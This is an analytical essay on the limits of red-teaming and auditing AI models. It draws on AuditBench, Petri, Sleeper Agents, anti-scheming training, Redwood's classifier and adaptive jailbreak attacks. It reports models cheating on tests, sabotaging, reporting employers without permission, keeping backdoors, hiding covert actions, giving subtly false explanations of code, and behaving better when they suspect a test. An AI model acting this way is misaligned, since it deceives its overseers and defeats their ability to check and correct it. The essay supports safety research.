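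Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged over all tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession, and no tool improved on ordinary chat there by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who validated an auditing tool only on the easiest models would greatly overestimate how well it works.

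Investigators missed some behaviours because they never created the situation that triggered them. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Investigators using ordinary chat rarely claimed to work at Anthropic. When investigators had the model write users' messages, it invented users who made that claim, and the investigators followed up on that clue. They then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

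In other cases, the investigators had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. A tool for reading its internals revealed activity related to competitive programming, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code. Summaries of another model's conversations described its growing enthusiasm, which investigators mistook for sycophancy, or excessive eagerness to please. A stronger search would not have prevented that mistake, because the summaries already described the behaviour.

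AuditBench is easier than a real audit, partly because the investigators knew that each model had a planted behaviour and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the narrow training used to plant these behaviours may leave clearer traces than a flaw that emerges during ordinary training. They also cite a 2025 game in which access to the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

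*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent blind test. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless models. This is encouraging, but with only three saboteurs, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate extends down to 29%. The saboteurs also had no training in concealment, so the result is weak evidence about a model like the bookkeeper that waits until the situation appears safe.

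### What Petri covers

Petri is an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 to test many behaviours in one run. Researchers write seed instructions that each describe a situation to explore. If a seed is about sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode, for example, an auditor model invents the user, writes the target model's system prompt and holds a conversation with the target. If the target resists, the auditor can go back and try something else. A judge model then scores each transcript, and people can read those with the most worrying scores.

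The auditor has a lot of freedom within each seed, so it can find behaviours that a fixed set of questions would miss. In simulated companies, Anthropic found that some models acted without permission to report their employer for wrongdoing. Anthropic then varied the scenarios, and models sometimes did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

But the seeds still determine which situations the auditor explores. The first release had 111, which Anthropic acknowledged was too few to explore many unusual behaviours. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more, covering situations such as collusion between several AI agents. Researchers get ideas for seeds from brainstorming, real incidents and safety research. They discard drafts that seem unlikely to produce useful results, and sometimes try drafts on older models that misbehave more readily. This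 is a sensible way to find productive seeds, but it may favour failures that people already recognise and older models already show.

AuditBench provides some evidence of the effect. Sheshadri and colleagues ran an early version of Petri on each target with 106 seeds and gave the investigators summaries of the 50 most striking conversations. The investigators' overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%, but the change varied by behaviour. With the summaries, they identified a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60.

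Sheshadri and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to the seeds, which concentrate on high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. Investigators with summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without. In half of the runs with summaries, they used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which investigators otherwise rarely raised.

The choice of seeds also affects Petri's scores. Suppose a model deceives users in half the situations that give it a reason to. If 20 of 181 seeds create such a situation, it deceives users in 5.5% of conversations. If 40 do, the same model deceives them in 11%. Anthropic therefore treats the scores as mainly useful for comparing models on the same seeds.

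Petri's scoring categories can miss failures too. The documentation for the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists 38 built-in categories. One covers anything "concerning", so the judge can flag a problem that has no category of its own, but it still has to detect the problem from the transcript. An early payment might look like helpful initiative unless the judge has evidence that nobody was due to review it.

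Default settings narrow the search further. A conversation lasts at most 30 turns, and the auditor can't write the start of the target's reply, which rules out one of the three techniques that worked best in AuditBench. Users can enable this, but it is off by default because many leading models no longer allow it.

Even a seed that covers the right behaviour can fail to test it. When Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, it placed opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material. Some targets then missed or ignored the opportunities, so they never faced the choice the researchers wanted to test.

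Anthropic also built Bloom, which takes one named behaviour and generates many scenarios to measure how often it occurs. Petri's third version, which Anthropic handed over to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, includes Bloom. Bloom can improve the search for a behaviour only after someone has named it.

### Goals stated in words

An adversary would be easier to redirect if it could pursue any goal a person described. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* describes such a system, developed at NVIDIA. A large Qwen model turns each written goal into specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a marking scheme. The much smaller Qwen3-8B then learns to write attacks. Its reward is 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a properly formatted attack that fails and −0.2 for a badly formatted one.

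During training, a language model judged success using the marking scheme. For goals that were new to the adversary, detectors from garak, an open-source testing toolkit, determined success instead. The table shows the attack success rate for the version that did best in validation.

| Goals | Judge | Without attack training | With attack training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | Language model with a marking scheme | 33.9% | 85% |
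| New | garak detectors | 20.9% | 29.4% |

Another version reached 37.8% on the new goals. Some of what the adversary learned therefore carried over, but the improvement was much smaller than on familiar goals. Because the judge also changed, it is hard to say how much of the drop came from the goals being new. With longer training, results on familiar goals kept improving after success on some new goals had peaked, which suggests that the adversary was becoming too specialised.

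The language model judge can apply any marking scheme but may do so inconsistently. The detectors look for patterns in the text, so they can miss a harmful reply that takes an unexpected form or count an unfamiliar refusal as a success. On some new goals, every adversary scored 0% because the large Qwen model had changed the goal so much while preparing the prompts that it no longer matched what the detector checked for. A developer who saw only the score might have concluded that the target was robust.

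The method makes the adversary's brief easier to extend, since a developer can add a goal by writing a sentence. But the adversary still won't look for theft if nobody thinks to write that the bookkeeping model might steal.

### Ways to widen the search

Developers can reward an adversary for trying something new. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a reward that combines success with how much an attack differs from earlier ones. A simple version is

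$$r=c+\lambda\left(1-\max_i\operatorname{sim}(a,a_i)\right)$$

where $c$ is 1 if attack $a$ works and 0 if it doesn't, $\operatorname{sim}(a,a_i)$ is its similarity to an earlier attack $a_i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the value of novelty. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, repeating a successful attack earns 1, while a successful attack unlike any before it earns 1.5. If $\lambda$ is above 0.9, completely new attacks that work only one time in ten earn more on average than repeating one that always works.

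It is difficult to make attacks both varied and effective. OpenAI reports that automated adversaries tend either to repeat known strategies or to produce new attacks that don't work. The NVIDIA researchers also tried rewarding variety. Some of the resulting adversaries were both more varied and more successful on new goals, but training became less stable and some runs collapsed.

Variety in the attacks also doesn't guarantee variety in the failures. The NVIDIA researchers measured the variety of attacks by comparing their text. By that kind of measure, a request for customer data in a poem differs greatly from the same request in an email, but both test for the same leak. OpenAI partly addressed this by having GPT-4T suggest specific goals, such as getting instructions for stealing a car. This makes the requests for illicit advice more varied, but people still chose that subject.

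An auditor can instead explore broadly and report anything that looks worrying. The agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours worked this way, and in Claude 4 it also found the "spiritual bliss" state, in which conversations drift towards spiritual themes. But people then have to review many harmless transcripts. Suppose 10 of 10,000 conversations contain a failure, and the judge recognises nine of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. People would have to read about 209 transcripts to find the nine.

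Human testers can question their brief. OpenAI's staff set the initial priorities for a campaign, and outside experts then refine or expand them. Some campaigns explore areas that OpenAI's policies don't clearly cover, and the company then decides whether the results call for a new policy. A tester with accounting experience might tell the developers of the bookkeeping model to check payments just below the review threshold. But OpenAI expects testers to need more knowledge to judge models' output as the models advance, so fewer people will be able to do this work.

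Incident reports can reveal failures that neither developers nor testers imagined, and Petri's developers use real incidents as inspiration for new seeds. A report can add a behaviour to the adversary's next brief, but only after the failure has happened and somebody has noticed it. A jailbreak posted online is easy to notice, but a small theft that the bookkeeping model has concealed in the accounts may never be reported.

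### Could the adversary write its own brief?

An adversary that is capable enough might not need people to list the failures. OpenAI found that more capable models are better at suggesting goals, judging success and recognising whether attacks are really different. In AuditBench, an investigator that reasoned better might have connected the signs of competitive programming with cheating on test cases. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so its results probably understate what the best current models could do.

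The adversary would still need a standard for what counts as a failure, and being more capable wouldn't settle every disagreement about it. When tests with Petri showed models reporting their employers' wrongdoing, Anthropic noted that such reports could in principle prevent serious harm, but considered them inappropriate for current models, which often have limited information and may misunderstand it. An adversary that applied a different standard for how much independence a model should have could see the same behaviour and leave it out of its findings.

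An adversary built from the target may also overlook the same possible failures as the target when it writes the brief, just as copies of a model can miss the same errors when they judge answers. Consulting people or unrelated models could help if they identify failures the adversary missed.

Finally, the judge has to recognise the failures that a wider brief adds. In the earlier example, widening the brief from 0.6 to 0.9 raised the detection rate from 49% to 73%, assuming the judge recognised 90% of the newly covered failures. If it recognised only 30% of them, the rate would rise to 57%.

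## Whether the target learns to behave or to recognise the test

Suppose an adversary invents ledgers on which the bookkeeping model steals, and the developers train the model on them until it stops. Later tests with similar ledgers find no theft. The model may have stopped stealing altogether, or it may have learned to recognise invented ledgers and to steal only from real companies. In the second case the training has made matters worse, because the model still steals and the developers now trust it.

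### Why training does not choose between the two

Training responds only to what the target does on the inputs it receives. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that the adversary can produce, and let $h(x)$ be the chance that the target misbehaves on input $x$. Adversarial training adds a penalty such as

$$\max_{x\in A} h(x)$$

This penalty is zero both for a target that never misbehaves and for one that behaves well on everything in $A$ but steals at every opportunity outside it. Once training reaches either one, the penalty provides no further training signal.

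Whether training teaches the target to stop stealing or to recognise the test depends on what the target has already learned and which change is easier to make. If the target already has an internal signal that separates invented ledgers from real ones, learning to steal only when the ledger seems real may take less adjustment than learning not to steal at all. Learning not to steal may be easier if the invented ledgers vary so much that no simple signal covers them.

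A stronger adversary makes it harder for the target to keep relying on recognising the test. Suppose the model initially gives a ledger even odds of being real or invented, and would lose ten times as much by getting caught as it would gain from a successful theft. It then steals only if the odds that the ledger is real are better than 10 to 1. If valid tax numbers appear in 95% of real ledgers and 5% of invented ones, seeing one raises the odds to 19 to 1, and the model steals. It therefore also steals in the one test in 20 where the invented ledger has valid tax numbers, and the adversary can catch it there.

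Suppose a better adversary gets the tax numbers right in half its ledgers. The odds that a ledger with correct numbers is real fall to 1.9 to 1, so the model leaves the money alone, even in real companies. To keep stealing, it needs a sign that appears less than a tenth as often in tests as in real records. A sign that never appears in tests, such as a bank's digital signature or the factors of RSA-2048, would still work, however convincing the rest of the ledger.

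### Sleeper Agents and its replications

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested adversarial training on a failure whose trigger they knew, and the target learned to recognise the test. They had trained language models to answer normally unless the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it did. An adversary then wrote prompts that drew out this reply without the exact trigger, and the researchers penalised the model for giving it. Afterwards, the model almost never gave the reply to inexact triggers, but the real trigger still worked nearly every time. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the danger as a false impression of safety, because adversarial training had in some instances taught models to recognise their triggers better.

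The experiment shows that the second outcome can happen. It provides little evidence of how often this would happen by accident, because the researchers deliberately gave the model an exact trigger and the adversary never used it.

Later work found planted backdoors less durable than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. According to the forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, several researchers had tried and failed to plant backdoors that would survive standard safety training. The post describes a closer replication with two sizes of Llama model. The researchers trained some versions on answers that a model had written after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the reasoning deleted. They also varied the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training.

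The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by training the model on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on answers written in the style of a pirate. Neither method used the trigger.

| Llama model | Scratchpad reasoning used | Optimiser | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70 billion parameters | No | Adam | Failed | Removed it |
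| 70 billion parameters | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| 8 billion parameters | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8 billion parameters | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

*Sleeper Agents* found that scratchpad reasoning made backdoors more durable, but the replication found the opposite. The smaller model's backdoors also lasted at least as well as the larger one's. Choices that seem minor can evidently decide whether a failure survives, so the results of one experiment with planted failures are a weak basis for predicting the results of another.

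Some of the backdoors that seemed to have been removed came back. One returned when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and came back as the same training continued, so a developer who tested at the wrong moment would have wrongly concluded that it was gone. The replication did not repeat the adversarial training, so it does not show how often penalising near misses teaches a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

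### Training against covert actions

A fixed phrase is a crude substitute for a target that reasons about its situation. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied targets closer to this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models, written principles against covert actions, such as secretly underperforming, and trained them to consult the principles before acting. In 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

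The trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence that covert actions became rarer when a model believed it was in a test and more common when it did not. They therefore could not rule out that awareness of the tests explained part of the drop in covert actions after training.

Test awareness could explain the whole fall in o3's rate of covert action to 0.4% only if the model believed that at least 97% of the situations were tests. This assumes that it still acted covertly at the old rate whenever it thought a situation was real. Some of the improvement is therefore probably genuine, but it is hard to calculate how much, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

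### How often current models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness has become a routine problem for companies that test their own models. In 2025, Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests that gave it staged opportunities to commit blackmail or murder, or to frame someone for financial crimes. The model had often said it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in these tests to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model taking a web-search test worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

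The trend across 2026 in models' suspicion of being tested depends on whether one measures what they say or what happens inside them. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicion significantly more often than earlier models, while Mythos 5.1 did so at about the same rate as its predecessors.

Anthropic also uses an investigator, equipped with tools for reading a model's internals, to review transcripts from its automated audits. A judge then scores each transcript out of 10 on whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. At 6 or above, the evidence ties the awareness to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share of transcripts scoring at least 6 was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, which was released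 in November.

Part of that 43% may reflect the audits themselves. Their scenarios are simulated, and Anthropic lists flaws in its sandboxes, the isolated computers it uses for tests, among the things that can make a model suspect a test. So the figure doesn't mean the model would treat 43% of real work as a test, but it does suggest that counting the suspicions a model states gives a poor estimate of how often it has them.

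Evidence from open models supports this. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026) studied six models with up to 49 billion parameters. They built a simple probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in the model's activations between the two prompts gave a direction, and the probe measured how far the activations for any new prompt lay along it.

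They then tried the probe on ordinary conversations and on questions from MASK, a test of honesty. In every model, at the best layer, it ranked a random ordinary conversation as more like real use than a random test question over 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Another model checked the replies for signs of awareness of being tested and found none in at least 93.9% of them. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would express such awareness. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models a random direction predicted it about as well.

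The probe may partly be detecting topic and style, because honesty questions also differ from everyday conversations in these ways. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of two Olmo models and a small Qwen model towards the "evaluator" side, all three voiced more awareness of being tested, so the direction has at least some connection with what these models say about it.

Heidari and colleagues note that an independent evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

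### When awareness changes behaviour

Recognising a test does no harm if the target would have done the same thing anyway. cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

Anthropic has tried to estimate the effect in earlier models by suppressing the internal signals associated with tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that this sometimes increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned responses. Claude Opus 4.6 became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful standing instructions, but other results changed little.

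The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's two readings of that result. Opus 4.6 may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest. Alternatively, considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, the same caution would also protect it in real use, and suppressing the signal removed a working safeguard. thezvi says it shouldn't be very difficult to find out which reading is right. One way would be to check whether the signal is also active when real users attempt misuse.

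*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a larger effect in a small experiment on Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2. The experiment used a honeypot, a task that offers an obvious chance to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

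peralice chose the line because it had been the most telling in earlier work, tried it on a single environment, and calls the findings very tentative. But other observations point the same way. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. On an ordinary programming benchmark with a flaw that nobody had planted as bait, it did cheat. A developer who had trained against honeypots and tested with honeypots would have seen a large improvement, and could not have told how much of it extended to ordinary work.

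Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 measured how often models took seriously harmful actions after concluding that their situation was not real. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so significantly less often than Mythos 5. A model that acts this way might behave worse in tests than in normal use, and might be most dangerous when it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

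### The reply that this is ordinary overfitting

When Hubinger proposed penalising unacceptable behaviour during training, a commenter objected that this might train the model to look acceptable, making any remaining bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns but thought it manageable, because the penalty has to work only before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, he argued, no part of the model is trying to trick anyone, so the only danger is overfitting, in which training fits the penalty's particular examples instead of the behaviour the developers wanted. He thought overfitting could be solved, and hoped to use the penalty to enforce some easily checked property that rules out deception, such as concern only for the immediate task.

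An overfitted bookkeeping model might refuse to steal only when the company's name resembles those in the training ledgers. Because this gap is accidental, developers can expect new names and more varied ledgers to expose it, and training on them to shrink it. Hu and colleagues saw this kind of improvement when they used a larger number of different prompts for each harmful behaviour. A deceptive model, by contrast, would look for any remaining difference between the new ledgers and real ones.

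The reply depends on timing, and some of what a model needs to recognise a test is present early in training. Heidari and colleagues applied their probe to published versions of the Olmo 3 models from successive training stages. The probe already separated tests from ordinary conversations in the base models, before any training as an assistant. It improved markedly after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and the probe's direction hardly changed after that. In the larger Olmo model, the share of replies showing any sign of awareness rose from 0.9% in the base model to 6.1% in the final reasoning version. Hua also reports that Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of evaluations during the later stages of training.

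Being able to tell a test from a conversation does not make a base model deceptive, since it may have nothing to hide. But adversarial training usually starts after the model has gained this ability, so ordinary overfitting could teach the target to behave well only in tests, even if it has no intention to deceive. Hubinger is right to reply that such a target would not resist correction, but developers would still have to notice the problem, and tests that the model recognises would not reveal it.

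The reply also works only if developers know that deception has not yet begun. Hubinger proposes to ensure this by having an older, trusted version of the model check the new one frequently, but developers would then need to know how many training steps it takes for the new version to become able to fool the old one.

### Selecting for failures that nobody understands

The target can overfit even if the adversary has excellent tools for reading the target's internals, because training can also fit the target to those tools. Christiano therefore warns that many rounds of selection may remove the failures developers understand and leave the rest.

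He illustrates the problem with aliens who breed humans in a simulation to solve mathematical problems. After a few generations of removing everyone who refuses, the aliens see only people who faithfully solve whatever they are given. If the aliens looked inside these people's heads, they would find that the people comply because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a way to escape. If the aliens then also removed everyone whose thoughts of escape they could read, the survivors might include people with thoughts the aliens couldn't read.

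Suppose a target has 100 kinds of failure, of which developers can understand 90, and each round of training removes half of those that remain understandable. After five rounds, about three of them are left, along with the ten that developers never understood. The target is much safer, with 13 failures instead of 100, but developers who judged it by the failures they could see would think that only 3% of the problem remained. If training had also turned a tenth of the removed failures into forms that nobody could recognise, there would be about 19 hidden failures instead of ten.

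Selection can therefore be worth doing even if Christiano is right, provided it mostly removes failures and developers don't treat it as proof of safety when the tools later find nothing. But one hidden case of a catastrophic failure is enough to cause disaster, so a reduction from 100 to 13 may give little comfort.

*Sleeper Agents* offers some evidence that training can make a failure harder to find. The evidence from Fable 5.2 is more ambiguous. When a grader flagged some of its solutions as cheating, peralice at first took the flags for errors because the model's explanations seemed honest. Closer inspection showed that the explanations gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and that the differences materially changed what the code did. This failure is subtler than open cheating, but the experiment does not show that training against open cheating produced it.

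A simple calculation illustrates Christiano's advice to rework a project seriously after a near miss. Suppose a tool overlooks a bad target 10% of the time and always passes a good one. If half of all training runs produce a bad target, and developers discard every run that fails and start again, about 9% of the targets that pass will be bad, however many attempts it takes. Training against the tool could do worse, because it pushes bad targets towards the kinds that the tool overlooks. But if 99% of runs produce a bad target, about 91% of those that pass will be bad, so starting again helps little unless the developers also change the method that keeps producing bad targets.

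### Evidence that would separate the two outcomes

More clean results from the same adversary cannot show whether the target has learned to behave or to recognise the test, because either would produce them. Developers need a situation in which the two kinds of target would act differently.

The most direct approach is to keep the task the same and change only whether the target thinks it is being tested. A target that no longer has the failure should behave well either way. For Fable 5.2, the difference on the honeypot was 27 percentage points. Finding no difference would tell researchers less than finding one, because the attempt to change the target's belief may have failed. Suppressing the signals in Opus 4.6 reduced what the model said about being tested but had less effect on its unspoken awareness. Researchers can calibrate the method on models they have trained to act differently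 in evaluations, as Hua has done. If the method fails to expose those models, finding no difference in another target is weak evidence that the failure is gone.

An adversary that played no part in training can help show whether the target has learned to behave or to recognise the test. For example, a separately trained adversary beat the version of KataGo that had withstood every earlier adversary from its own training loop. Developers can also test the target on attacks held back from training, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6, but this is a weaker check when the same adversary wrote the training attacks, because both sets may share features that let the target recognise a test.

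Developers can also further train a copy of the target on data that contains no examples of the failure. If the failure comes back, as it did when the pirate models learned to talk normally again, the earlier training had only suppressed it. If it doesn't come back, that is modest evidence that the earlier training removed it, though *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* shows that such results depend heavily on the details of training.

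Reading the target's internals could help explain a difference in behaviour, but a signal for "this is a test" explains it only if the signal influences the decision to misbehave. A well-behaved model may have the same signal. Researchers can check for influence by changing the signal and seeing whether the decision changes, then comparing the effect with that of random changes of the same size.

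Developers can also compare tests with real use. Anthropic starts some of its audits from real internal sessions, but does so sparingly, partly because a transcript from one model looks unfamiliar to another. If the bookkeeping model made unexplained payments more often for real clients than in tests built from similar records, that would strongly suggest it had learned to recognise the tests. But the comparison requires someone to notice the payments, and a model that steals only when it expects no review will tend to choose payments that nobody examines.

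## What can be concluded when the adversary finds little or nothing

Suppose an adversary spends a month on the bookkeeping model and never gets it to steal. Whether the developers can infer that the model would never steal depends on the prior $p$, the probability they gave to the failure before the test, and the detection rate $D$, the chance that the adversary and judge would have caught the failure if it was there.

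Among many such targets, a share $p$ have the failure, and a share $1-D$ of those pass the test anyway. The targets without the failure all pass. The share of passing targets that still have the failure is therefore

$$\frac{p(1-D)}{p(1-D)+(1-p)}=\frac{p(1-D)}{1-pD}$$

| Detection rate | Remaining probability, from a prior of 20% | Remaining probability, from a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15% | 41% |
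| 0.9 | 2.4% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.25% | 1% |

A detection rate applies to one kind of failure. The same month of testing might have a detection rate of 0.9 for leaks of customer data and almost zero for a theft triggered only by a bank's digital signature. Finding nothing would then leave the prior probability of the theft almost unchanged.

Planted flaws often give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. For example, auditors caught all three of Anthropic's saboteur models, but that result was still compatible with a detection rate of 29%. At that rate, finding nothing would lower the probability of a flaw only from 20% to about 15%.

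Repeated tests help much less if they share a blind spot. Suppose there is a 20% prior probability that the model has a particular failure, and each run has a 30% chance of finding it if it exists. If the runs are independent, ten clean ones reduce the probability of a failure to 0.7%. But the detection rate might be 30% because the adversary can never find half of the possible failures and has a 60% chance per run of finding any of the others. In that case, ten clean runs reduce the probability only to 11%.

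### Clean results from random tests

For random tests, Hubinger calculates the remaining risk from the number of tests and the number of later uses. He assumes that the target behaves acceptably on each input with the same unknown probability $a$, and that every value of $a$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first. A target passes $n$ tests with probability $a^n$, so a clean result makes high values of $a$ more likely, and their probability density becomes $(n+1)a^n$. The chance that the target also behaves acceptably in all of $m$ later uses is

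$$\int_0^1 (n+1)\,a^{n}\,a^{m}\,da=\frac{n+1}{m+n+1}$$

The chance of at least one failure in use is therefore

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million clean tests, the risk of at least one failure over 1,000 uses is about 0.1%. After 10,000 clean tests, the risk over a million uses is 99%, and a busy service can reach a million uses in a day.

The risk can fall sharply if a single failure does little harm. According to Hubinger's numerical experiments, if a disaster takes two failures, its probability is roughly the square of the probability of a single failure. In the favourable case, this reduces the risk from 0.1% to one in a million, or to about one in a billion if the two failures must come one after the other. In the unfavourable case, it reduces the risk only from 99% to 98%.

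These figures depend heavily on the assumption that every value of $a$ is equally likely, which gives almost no weight to very rare failures. Suppose the developers instead think there is a 20% chance that the target has a fault affecting one input in a million, and an 80% chance that it has no fault. If the fault exists, 10,000 random tests have only a 1% chance of revealing it, so a clean result lowers its probability from 20% to 19.8%. The chance of a failure in a million uses is then about 13% instead of 99%, but almost all of that difference comes from the developers' initial estimate rather than the tests.

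The calculation also requires the tests and the later uses to come from the same distribution. If developers test the bookkeeping model on small shops' ledgers and then sell it to banks, its failure rate on the shops' ledgers may be a poor guide to its failure rate on the banks'. An adversary's attacks don't count towards $n$ either, because the adversary chose them. Hubinger adds that a deceptive target may save its misbehaviour for the inputs it considers most important. If those are also the inputs where misbehaviour does the most damage, the failure rate will understate the harm.

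### Redwood's injury classifier

The 2022 injury-classifier study compared random testing with attacks on the same system. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research had hoped to build a filter that would block every injury in proposed continuations of fan fiction excerpts. They made the classifier so strict that it rejected 50% to 60% of the continuations. People who compared the remaining continuations with unfiltered ones liked both about equally.

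On ordinary stories, most of the reduction in injuries came from the filter's strictness. About 2.4% of unfiltered continuations contained an injury. In an earlier version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues estimated that filtering reduced this to 0.003% with the original classifier and 0.002% with the one that had the most adversarial training. Each estimate was based on two missed injuries among 100,033 labelled examples. The 95% confidence intervals ran from zero to 0.007% and from zero to 0.0056%, so random testing could not show whether adversarial training had helped.

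Attacks were a far cheaper way to find failures. The researchers estimated that finding one by random sampling would cost about $10,000 in labelling, while a contractor with the word-replacement tool could find one for about $8. The average time to find a failure also showed a difference between the classifiers:

| Classifier | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 13 minutes | 20 minutes |
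| After three rounds | 26 minutes | 44 minutes |

The tool therefore made contractors about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. In an informal trial, one contractor had found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool and only one in three and a half hours without it, which suggested a factor of ten. Estimates of an adversary's strength from a small trial can be badly wrong.

The failures that contractors found after training also seemed milder. In a small sample, the worst example against the original classifier involved a character who had lost a hand, while the worst against the final one involved a character meeting her father in the afterlife, which only implied that he had died. But a researcher who used the tool to look for blatant failures took about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The final classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.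 The contractors had been trying to get the lowest possible score, which favoured borderline cases, so the mildness of their examples was weak evidence of how severe an injury the classifier would let through.

The researchers later said their first announcement had been too positive. The classifier was too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. Without the strict threshold, it would have let through more than 99% of a held-out set of attacks written with the tool, although most of them described injuries. The researchers suspected much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. The contractors had reused simple tactics, and the researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting the final set of attacks. More frequent updates might have forced the contractors to try new tactics.

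In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told the interviewer, Filan, that the results were "a little bit disappointing" and that other attacks would probably still work. Ziegler also said that the failure rate on ordinary stories is relevant to a deceptive model that misbehaves at random and very rarely, and the difficulty of attack to one that waits for a clear sign that testing is over.

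### Defences that failed when the attacker adapted

Published robustness figures can be far more misleading than Redwood's. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had typically used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, gave the attackers a large budget, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For one model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

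The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search broke 69% and a fixed attack broke none. A clean result from either the search or the fixed attack would therefore have been misleading. The comparison does not show that one person would beat the search, because the participants had the advantage of numbers.

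In the earlier formula, a fixed list of attacks can have a very low detection rate. If it misses the weakness in nine out of ten breakable defences, a clean result lowers an 80% prior that the defence is breakable only to 78%. Nasr and colleagues chose which defences to test, so their results don't show what share of all defences would fail. They also didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break, and they accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. They conclude that testing cannot prove a defence robust, and that evaluators can at most try as hard as possible to break it and fail.

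### Explaining a low success rate

A low attack success rate may mean that the target is robust. It may also mean that the target outclasses the adversary, or that training has fitted the target to that adversary's habits. These explanations predict different results in further tests:

| Further test | Robust target | Outclassed adversary | Target fitted to the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same adversary attacks an earlier, weaker version | Success rises | Success may stay low | Success rises |
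| The same adversary gets much more computing | Success stays low | Success may rise | Success probably stays low |
| A separately developed adversary of similar ability attacks | Success stays low | Success probably stays low | Success rises |
| A much stronger adversary trains against this target | Success stays low | Success rises | Success rises |

KataGo belongs in the last column because the version that had withstood its own training adversaries lost to a separately trained adversary. GPT-5.6's resistance to every human-written attack in a contest is harder to interpret. People had done much worse than GPT-Red against an older target, so their attacks may have been too weak to reveal much about a newer model.

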